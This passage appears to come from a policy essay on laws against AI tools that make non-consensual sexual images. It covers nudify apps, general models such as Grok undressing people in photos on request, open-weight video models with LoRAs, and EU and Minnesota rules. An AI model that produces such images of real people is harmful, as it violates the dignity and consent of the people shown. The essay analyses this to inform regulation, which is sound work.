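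The compromise worked better when abusers needed a specialized tool. Wan can animate a person from one photo without a LoRA of that person's face, and Grok undressed people in photos in response to a one-line request. Ding and colleagues cite a report that people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. A law that covers only tools designed for abuse doesn't apply to any of these products. If such a law removed every nudify app, some customers would switch to a general product they already use.

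For products that a company runs on its own computers, legislators can close this gap without restricting open weights. The company can block requests, suspend users and correct its safeguards within days, as X partly did in January. Minnesota's law and the EU's second rule already apply to services whose main purpose is innocent. The drawback for users is that filters also refuse some lawful requests.

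A general model that anyone can download is harder to deal with, because its developer can build in safeguards before release but can't enforce them afterwards. For now, running a good video model at home takes an expensive graphics card and some patience, so it mainly attracts people who are already committed. Restricting the apps would still stop many less committed people. But volunteers keep making the software easier to install and faster to run. Once a general model runs on an ordinary laptop with one click, people won't need an app, a hub or a payment service to use it, and most measures taken after the model's release will have little effect on them.

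A model's legal position can also change without any action by its developer. A model that takes skill to misuse today may take none once somebody else publishes an easy interface or a ready-made LoRA. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for its ban until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could usefully clarify whether downloading a LoRA counts as "significant technical modification". If it does, a developer could release a model that becomes an undressing tool after one download and still comply with the ban. If it doesn't, developers of open image models would have to show that their safeguards are reasonable and adequate even when users add LoRAs, and current safeguards often don't meet that standard.
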